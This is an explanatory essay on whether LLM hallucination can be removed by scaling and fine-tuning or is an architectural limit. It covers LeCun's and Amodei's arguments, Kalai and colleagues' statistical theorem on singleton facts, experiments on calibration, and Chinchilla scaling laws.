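# Can More Data and Fine-Tuning Bring AI to Human-Level Intelligence, or Is Hallucination an Architectural Limit?

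## The two arguments and the terms they use

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by predicting what comes next. These models sometimes present plausible but false statements as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In May 2025, they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of them searched the web, and all three gave a wrong title. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek named a 2005 Harvard thesis on algebraic methods, and Meta's Llama named a 2007 MIT thesis on learning to play games. Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote his dissertation in 2001.

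Hallucination persists even in state-of-the-art models despite years of work by developers, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). People disagree about what this means. Some hold that hallucinations result from a design that cannot reach human-level intelligence, and that developers' fixes leave that design unchanged. Others hold that more data, larger models and further training are steadily removing them. Human-level intelligence here means roughly the ability to do and learn the range of cognitive tasks that people can.

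### How developers build a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A transformer's input is a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a step called self-attention, the network compares these tokens with one another, so it can use a relevant word near the beginning of a page when processing a word near the end.

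The transformer computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In this procedure, called autoregressive generation, a model's own output becomes part of its input. When DeepSeek's model generated the year of Kalai's dissertation, for example, the text it was continuing already contained the title it had invented.

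Training sets the values of the parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, according to an interview with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026); 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labeled true or false. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently.

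Everything after that is post-training. Fine-tuning means further training on selected examples or feedback, such as good answers that experts have written. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs. A person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Programs and proofs are easy to score because a computer can run the program or check the proof. Other answers more often need a human judge. Developers also use reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

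Scaling means using more data, parameters or computation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, listed seven factors early in 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*: computing power, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of data, the length of training, a training objective that can keep growing, and two factors that concern numerical stability. His hypothesis, which he says he has held since 2017, is that little else matters and that clever new methods matter least.

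### The sceptical argument

LeCun is the best-known holder of the sceptical view. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Meta in November 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Hallucination comes from how a language model works: the model produces likely text, and no part of it checks that text against the facts.
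2. Fine-tuning corrects cases one at a time.
3. The cases are unlimited.
4. Therefore fine-tuning will not turn a language model into a human-level intelligence.

LeCun makes the case about fine-tuning in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. Experts write answers, developers retrain the model on them, and the cost rises as the range of questions grows. Developers can cover the common questions, but "there's always a long tail of other questions and prompts", on which a system that had seemed brilliant produces nonsense. The premise about how models work appears in another 2026 interview, which the financial news site 鉅亨網 reported in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*. According to that report, LeCun argues that nobody can eliminate hallucination from autoregressive generation, and that training on human feedback makes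 bad output less likely but doesn't rule it out.

On a December 2025 podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), Yann LeCun said that hiring thousands of people to train a model in post-training was "just never going to work" as a path to superintelligence. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world, but granted that next-word prediction performs very well in programming and mathematics.

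The long-tail argument against fine-tuning depends mostly on the premise that corrections come one at a time. The long tail is a problem for fine-tuning only if each correction helps just with questions close to the example it came from. A child who has learned addition from a few hundred sums can add numbers that appeared in none of them, so an endless supply of questions is not an obstacle in itself.

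The argument also needs another step before its conclusion, because people misremember and bluff too, so a leftover rate of false statements would not by itself separate a model from a person. LeCun thinks the failures reveal missing abilities, chiefly the ability to predict what an action will lead to and to search for a plan. 鉅亨網's report gives the example of a user who asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, and fail to account for the need to bring the car. 鉅亨網 attributes this to the lack of any internal model of physical cause and effect, which it treats as a different fault from ordinary hallucination. Eliminating hallucination entirely would therefore leave LeCun's main objection in place.

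### The opposing argument

Amodei holds the opposing view, whose premises are these:

1. Failures become rarer as developers scale up models and training.
2. Corrections generalise: training on a broad enough range of tasks also improves performance on tasks outside that range.
3. Nothing in the design of language models stops this trend.
4. Therefore continued scaling and training will reach human-level intelligence.

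In the interview with Patel, Amodei answers the long-tail objection almost directly. He says reinforcement learning is not meant to teach a model every possible skill, just as pretraining was never meant to show it every possible combination of words. As evidence, he compares two early OpenAI language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen.

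Amodei sees reinforcement learning following the same pattern, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, with scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. He gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His doubt about the method itself concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in 2026, in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that another year or two of the same scaling trend would probably be enough.

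The claim that nothing stops the trend is an extrapolation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, challenges it in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). He argues that scaling laws are observed regularities, not laws of nature, and that they describe how well a model predicts words, which he distinguishes from comprehension. Marcus also wrote in February 2025 that pure scaling had already failed. That forecast looks wrong if he meant that progress would stall, since AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by mid-2026, according to Amodei. His logical point still holds, because a trend can stop even if it has been consistent so far.

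Another difficulty is that Amodei's evidence concerns what models can do, and ability and truthfulness don't always go together. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers every question with "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but nobody would call it intelligent. OpenAI similarly argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain, or decline to answer, when it is uncertain. Conversely, a model might solve hard math problems and still invent a stranger's birthday. Whether the hallucination rate falls or stays high is therefore weak evidence about whether human-level intelligence is near or out of reach.

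Both men have a commercial interest in the debate. Anthropic sells access to language models, and AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion for its alternative, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

### What "architectural" can mean

Sceptics often call hallucination an architectural problem. That description can refer to at least four claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

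In the narrowest sense, the architecture is the transformer, a particular arrangement of layers and attention. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the transformer causes hallucination, or that a different kind of network trained on the same text would hallucinate less. Their statistical account of how false statements arise uses no property of transformers, although they accept that a specific architecture can add errors of its own.

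Other people use "architecture" to mean token-by-token generation. This is separate from the transformer design, since a transformer need not work that way. Google trained BERT, also a transformer, to restore damaged text. LeCun objects in *Learning Abstractions* that a model that emits one token after another never searches through possible answers and tests them. Kalai and colleagues write that, leaving computation aside, generating one token at a time matters no more than the fact that human speakers produce one word at a time.

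The prediction objective in pretraining is to match the distribution of text in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to this objective. It is a feature of training, so developers can change it without changing the network's architecture. Reinforcement learning already does this by training the model to produce outputs that score well rather than outputs that resemble the corpus. If the objective is the cause, hallucination is built into the base model, and how much of it reaches the user depends on post-training.

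Finally, "architectural" can mean that a component is missing. LeCun's main candidate is a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* adds lasting memory as another missing component, because a language model works within a fixed span of text and does not learn from new experience.

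However, the claim is hard to test because developers can add components. Some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. LeCun says these are "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models), and he regards document search and other tools as outside additions that don't change how the model learns. By that definition, a chatbot that stopped hallucinating because it looked everything up would not be evidence against his claim, though a user who only wanted correct answers would consider the problem solved.

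### Which errors count, and out of how many

Definitions of hallucination differ too. OpenAI counts only untrue answers that the model gives confidently. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, defines hallucination as any false information that a model outputs. Another common definition covers any output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt, so a correctly guessed birthday would still be a hallucination.

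Researchers also separate errors that contradict the prompt, which they call intrinsic, from errors that contradict the training data or the world, which they call extrinsic. The errors in the dissertation titles are extrinsic. To illustrate an intrinsic error, Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is one, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as seven. A model may get a birthday wrong because the date was never in its training data, but a missing fact can't explain the miscounted letters, because the word is in the question.

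Even when people agree on which answers are false, they divide the number of false answers by different totals. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. It was wrong on 30% of all questions and 33% of the 90 it answered. Of the 40 it did not get right, it answered 75% wrongly and abstained on the rest. The table compares this invented model with two real ones, using OpenAI's published results for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns follow from the others by division.

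| Model | Right | Wrong (share of all questions) | Abstained | Wrong, as share of answers given | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 30% | 10% | 33% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

The ranking of two models can depend on the total used to calculate their error rates. The invented model looks more reliable than gpt-5-thinking-mini when the total is all answers given, but much less reliable when it is all questions not answered correctly. The first rate helps a user decide how far to trust an answer. The second measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of none when it lacks the right one, so it can be very high even if the model is seldom wrong. Accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers from unanswered questions, so o4-mini scores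 two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers.

People often publish hallucination rates without saying what they are percentages of. The website Live in the Future lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. These add up to 143%, so they cannot both be percentages of all the questions. If the 86% refers to the 43% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, the model gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions.

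Kalai and colleagues count a response, however long, as an error if it contains at least one plausible falsehood. By that rule, a biography with one false statement out of twenty is a hallucinated response, while counting each statement separately would give it an error rate of 5%.

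## Why training on text produces false statements

Language models repeat some falsehoods because people have written them on the internet. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would produce false statements even if every sentence in its training data were true. They show that producing valid statements is harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, so a model that cannot tell true from false on some subject will also produce falsehoods about it.

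The proof must account for models that never err, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that recites random passages from an error-free corpus. Pretraining rewards matching the probabilities of text in general, including text that isn't in the corpus, and neither of these models does that. A model that matched those probabilities perfectly would also never err, but it would need an impractical amount of data. Real base models, trained on a large but finite corpus, fall between these extremes and match the probabilities fairly well.

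### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues leave out gibberish and divide plausible statements into V, the set of valid statements, and E, the set of errors. |V| and |E| are the sizes of the two sets. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The base model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to the statements in E.

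The judging task is a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its statements are samples from the training distribution, so they are all valid. The other half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. The test-taker labels each statement valid or invalid, and err_iiv is the share of wrong labels.

A language model can take this test without further training because it already assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. (1/|E| is the probability that each error would get if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.) The main result links the two rates:

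err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at one threshold, 1/|E|. It is the absolute difference between two totals for the statements whose probability under the model is above that threshold. One is their total probability under the model, and the other is their total probability under the training distribution.

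The proof treats the two kinds of wrong label separately. Suppose first that the model gives an error a probability above the threshold, so the rule labels it valid. The test contains that error with probability 1/(2|E|), so the wrong label adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. The model produces the same error with probability above 1/|E|, which adds more than twice as much to err.

Now suppose the model gives some valid statements so little probability that the rule labels them invalid. Each has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model, so together they have at most |V|/|E|, even though they may be common in the training text. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. Valid statements make up only a small part of the model's probability there, so errors must make up the rest.

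For a single birthday, the lower bound can be almost exact. Suppose the training data never mentions a person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the rule labels them all invalid, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, less than a thousandth of a percentage point higher.

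### Why miscalibration is small after pretraining

The result is weak if δ is large, so the argument depends on pretraining keeping δ small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on statements above the threshold, but those statements make up only 60% of the training distribution. Scaling the probabilities of those statements down slightly, and the rest up to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss under this kind of rescaling. Once no small adjustment reduces the loss, δ must therefore be zero. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to rescale its probabilities this way, which is a mild requirement for a large model.

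A small δ is also a weak condition. The model in the birthday example had no knowledge of the birthdays and still had a δ of zero. Kalai and colleagues compare the condition to asking that a weather forecaster's average forecast match the average frequency of rain. A forecaster can do that without being able to tell wet days from dry ones.

Experiments on real models mostly support the assumption, although they measure related kinds of calibration rather than δ itself. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

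Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the test to open questions. They sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was not reliable in instruction-tuned models (those post-trained to follow instructions), or when a model reasoned in writing before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the good calibration of base models much as Kalai and colleagues do. They argue that a miscalibrated model could reduce its loss with an easy adjustment, and that pretraining tends to find such adjustments.

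*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised a standard measure of calibration error by 13.1%. The theorem therefore describes base models much better than it describes the chatbots people use.

### Facts that appear only once

To explain which subjects lead to false statements, Kalai and colleagues look at what makes it hard to classify a statement as true or false, starting with facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples and apply them to new words, but no rule connects a person's name to their birthday, so seeing a million other birthdays doesn't help the model work out one it hasn't seen.

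In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has a single right answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. Each training example contains either an answer to a question or "I don't know", which counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples.

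The singleton rate matters because of an estimate that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once in the record, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. This is because a sighting chosen at random from the record has a 20% chance of being of a species missing from the other 99. Likewise, if 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear only once, about 20% of further examples would give the birthday of someone whose birthday is not in the data.

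On those questions, no learning algorithm can beat chance. The proof uses a neat step. Training cannot depend on an answer that was not in the data, so the mathematics is the same if that answer is picked at random after training has ended. The result is that, with a probability of at least 99%, any algorithm's error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 stands for the two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance variation in the training sample.

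The term 2/364 subtracts only about 0.005 from a singleton rate of 0.20. The allowance for chance matters far more, as the table shows. The table's last column comes from a companion result that there is an efficient and perfectly calibrated algorithm whose error rate, again with 99% probability, is no higher than the figure shown.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Lower bound for any algorithm | Upper bound for the calibrated algorithm |
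|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None (the result is negative) | 0.241 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ | 0.201 |

The bounds are weak for small N because the proof is conservative, and they don't mean that a model with less data would err less. The common summary that the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate holds only approximately, for a large sample and a well-calibrated model. This hallucination rate is also measured over questions asked as often as they come up in the training text, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people would see more errors than the bound suggests.

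Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough, as the calibrated algorithm also shows. It memorises every answer in the data. For a question that the data never answers, it abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does and otherwise guesses at random. If one in ten texts about people whose birthdays never appear in the data called the birthday unknown, the algorithm would abstain a tenth of the time and invent a date the rest of the time. Its abstention rate comes from how often writers express ignorance, which is unrelated to what the algorithm has memorised.

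*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already proved a simpler version of this result for a model that generates statements without being asked a question and cannot abstain. Such a model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, called monofacts, minus the model's miscalibration. One example in the paper is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Almost any such post that a model made up would be false, and perhaps half of the real ones appear only once. A calibrated model would then hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it generates.

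Kalai and Vempala also note that their argument gives no reason to expect hallucinations about facts that the training data repeats, or about systematic facts such as sums, which a model can work out from a rule. This fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong. But the argument doesn't explain invented references to books and articles as well, and these are among the best-known hallucinations. Publications usually appear in several places, such as authors' web pages, library catalogues and other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

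### Models that fit the task poorly

A model can also fail to learn a clear pattern in its training text. Kalai and colleagues distinguish cases where no setting of the model's parameters would represent the pattern well from cases where a good setting exists but training has not found it. For the first kind, they prove that if even the best validity classifier available to a family of models often mislabels statements, every model in that family must often produce errors.

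One example is the trigram model, a common type of language model in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two words before it. Consider the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". When a trigram model has to choose between "her" and "his", the two preceding words are "out of" in both sentences. If both openings are equally common and the only options are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the choice depends on the first word of the sentence, which the model does not use. A version that used more words of context could solve the problem, but the data it needs grows exponentially with the number of words.

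This is an architectural limit, and developers overcame it with newer architectures such as the transformer, which can use the "She" at the start of the sentence.

Letter counting is a less clear-cut case. Language models process tokens rather than letters, and DeepSeek's model receives the word DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. This makes the Ds awkward to count, and DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong answers. The company's reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled out the word, checked each letter and correctly counted one D. R1 also generates text token by token, so fixing the error did not require abandoning autoregressive generation. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for this task than V3, assuming the two had similar training data.

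The contrast with birthdays matters for the sceptical argument because better training or a better design can remove errors that come from a poor fit, but neither can supply a birthday that nobody wrote down. Letter-counting errors, which come from a poor fit, have already been removed in at least one case.

Base models also copy errors from their training data, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, though post-training reduces some of these. Models make mistakes, too, on questions that differ from anything in their training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in the training data and may lead some models to answer wrongly. Some problems, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

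### What the theorem covers

The theorem by Kalai and colleagues does not assume a transformer or token-by-token generation, because it concerns only the probabilities that a model assigns to whole documents. The probability of a document equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end, so any distribution over documents can be written as a series of next-token predictions. Computing the right probabilities one token at a time may still be difficult for a particular network, which the theorem does not address.

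The result is stronger because it assumes error-free training data. If a model produces false statements even when trained on such data, cleaning the corpus cannot prevent all of them. Real corpora contain errors, so models trained on them may produce false statements more often.

The condition on δ makes the result much narrower, because the theorem allows a model to avoid errors if it stops imitating the distribution of its training text. For example, a model makes no errors if it always responds "I don't know" when asked for the birthday of the person whose birthday the training data omits. If texts about that person's birthday always give a date, the model puts all its probability on a response that such texts never contain, so δ is 1 and the lower bound falls below zero.

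Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use in conversation, but it shows that hallucination isn't logically necessary. Kalai and Vempala had similarly warned that their bound "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Developers still have not trained models to abstain reliably, which Kalai and colleagues attribute mainly to tests that reward guessing.

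These results weaken the first premise of the sceptical argument, that no part of a language model checks its text against the facts. A base model has a rough check, because its probabilities can separate many valid statements from errors. The check fails on arbitrary facts that are missing from the data, such as an unseen birthday, but a system of any other design, including one built on LeCun's principles, could not work these out either. Such a system could decline to answer, but so can a transformer with suitable post-training.

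### Experiments on the singleton rate

The theory predicts that hallucination rises with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experimental test. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, because they could train thousands of them and control everything about the data. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, taken from the film database IMDb. A hallucination combined real names into a false fact, such as a film paired with the wrong director. Miao and Kearns varied how often facts were repeated and trained each model on 10,000 examples.

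As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed well below the singleton rate, which is consistent with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when the rate was lower. The exact relationship varied with the model's type and size, so nobody can use it to calculate a chatbot's hallucination rate from its training data.

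They also tested the other half of the theory, that a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated. Late in training the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The model became overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy at completing facts stayed roughly the same. Without the repetition, accuracy would have kept improving slowly and the hallucination rate would have stayed high.

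Repetition worked less well on the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by only 8 to 10%, and repeating them late increased it. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a modern chatbot. Miao and Kearns add that repetition could make a model bring up the repeated facts too often, or make it worse at learning general rules.

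Kalai and colleagues write that this work "largely corroborates" their account. The evidence comes from small models and simple facts, and it is not fully independent, since Kalai and Vempala were the paper's two named reviewers. A direct test on a leading chatbot would require its training data, which companies rarely release.

### Disputed assumptions

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine the theory's assumptions in the most detail, focusing on Kalai and Vempala's original version. They conclude that a model cannot avoid hallucination simply by giving up calibration if it still produces statements that were not in its training data, which they call innovation.

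Their argument rests on two assumptions from the original theory. The first is that at most K statements are true, out of a vastly larger number of possible statements. The second is that, once the training data is fixed, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If there are |U| unseen statements, each one has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. So whether a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements or concentrates it on one, on average nearly everything new it produces is false.

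Under the theorem, a model must be miscalibrated to avoid errors on unseen facts, but miscalibration alone isn't enough. For example, a model that always gives 7 March as an unknown person's birthday is badly calibrated and almost always wrong. A model makes fewer of these errors if it stops guessing, either by abstaining or by keeping to what the data contains.

Das and Srivastava also conclude that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model produces new statements. Kalai and Vempala's weaker bound has an error term that grows with the size of the corpus, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava remove that term without the extra assumption Kalai and Vempala used to remove it. Their result concerns only the share of new statements that are false, so more data could still reduce how often a model needs to produce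 new statements.

The weakest point of this framework is its assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for an unseen sum that a model can work out, or for a conclusion that follows from two facts in the data. As Das and Srivastava point out, the framework does not define truth by what a statement means. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, and as a hallucination otherwise. For a model that learns only from Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain is a hallucination. Both teams extend their results to cases where some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others, as long as the likelihoods differ only by a limited factor.

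This limits what we can conclude about intelligence from these results. Reasoning consists largely of reaching true statements that nobody has supplied, and the framework excludes the patterns that make this possible. The 2025 theorem is more general because it relates a model's error rate to how well the model can classify statements, and a model that has learned a rule can classify new statements correctly. Only the theorem's result on arbitrary facts assumes that no pattern exists.

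Das and Srivastava tested what happens when the assumption fails, using about 2,350 short customer reviews and simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. The share of the models' output that was new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true. A model with so little context often produces garbled sentences when it departs from its training data, so the test provides little evidence about false statements in fluent text. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models. They suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true could reduce hallucination even in a model that keeps producing new statements.

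Another line of theory drops the assumptions about probability and examines what a learner can do if it receives only valid examples of an unknown language and no feedback on its errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, work such as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas's *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a learner to keep making errors indefinitely, provided that they stay below a set rate. This makes some collections of languages learnable, but others remain unlearnable at any error rate. The "languages" here are abstract sets of strings, so these results don't predict how often a chatbot will err. They do suggest that the trade-off between covering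 a subject broadly and avoiding errors also arises without Kalai and Vempala's assumptions.

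## What more data and larger models change

More training data should reduce hallucinations about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, because a model can learn them only if they appear in the data. More parameters should help too, because a larger network can store more facts. Researchers have measured the effect of scaling most thoroughly on prediction loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises, and much less on false statements.

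### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers at the AI company DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A simple formula described their final loss, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants estimated from the training runs.

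E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because people can continue most sentences in several ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a network of limited size. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that, as computing budgets grow, developers should increase parameters and training data in equal proportion. Earlier work at OpenAI had recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. To test its conclusion, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger that was trained with the same amount of computation on about a quarter of the text.

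Later work supported this advice but not the published exponents. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of points in a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and its paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to distort the predictions. The new estimates were 0.3478 for α and 0.3658 for β. These estimates supported the original advice on dividing the budget, as did *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

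Halving the data term requires 2^(1/β) times as much data. That is about 12 times as much if β is 0.28, and about 6.5 times as much if β is 0.37.

The re-estimated formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, made up of 1.82 from E, 0.08 from the model-size term and 0.08 from the data term (the terms don't add up exactly because of rounding). E, which scaling cannot remove, is over 90% of the total. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens, a typical amount today, would cut the data term from 0.08 to 0.03 and the total loss by about 2%.

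That calculation goes far beyond the runs the formula was fitted to, none of which used more than about 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate in computing power. An alternative formula in *Skaling* (2026) mostly extrapolates better. In one test that fitted both formulas to a restricted set of runs, the new formula's error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the older one's.

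### Why lower loss need not mean fewer false answers

Most of the remaining loss reflects choices of wording that don't affect whether the text is true. An E of 1.82 corresponds to choosing among about six equally likely tokens. Even a perfect model would have this much uncertainty, because a writer might choose "big" or "large", or end the sentence early.

The loss is also an average over all tokens, so rare facts barely affect it. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays has a loss of about 5.9 on the date. If one token in a million depended on such a date, this even spread would add about 0.000006 to the average loss. A developer could not see this in a loss curve, but a user who asked for one of these birthdays would almost always get a wrong answer.

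Even on a single question, the loss can fall without changing the answer. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 40%, while a wrong answer has 50%. The loss on the right answer falls from 2.3 to 0.9, but a model that always gives its most probable answer is still wrong. Conversely, a tiny fall in loss could correct the answer if it makes the right answer slightly more probable than the wrong one. Loss also doesn't show whether a model will abstain after post-training.

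### How rare facts behave as data grows

When a corpus grows, some facts that had appeared only once appear again, and the model is more likely to learn them. But the new text also adds facts that appear only once, so the singleton rate falls more slowly than one might expect.

How quickly the number of singletons, or facts that appear only once in a training corpus, grows with more data depends on how much more common some facts are than others. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) examined about 65,000 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. A concept's frequency was roughly proportional to 1/k^1.24, where k is its rank from most to least common. If facts in a training corpus followed the same pattern and each example were an independent sample, the number of singletons would grow in proportion to about D^0.81, where D is the number of examples.

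If 200,000 examples in a corpus of 1 million each contain a fact that appears nowhere else, making the corpus ten times larger would raise the number of these singletons to about 1.28 million but lower the singleton rate from 20% to 13%. The number of facts that appear at least twice would also rise more than sixfold, so the model could learn far more. Halving the singleton rate would take about 36 times as much data. These figures are only illustrative, because the exponent varied from about 1 for broad fields to between 3 and 4 for niche topics, and nobody has shown that birthdays follow the same pattern as academic concepts.

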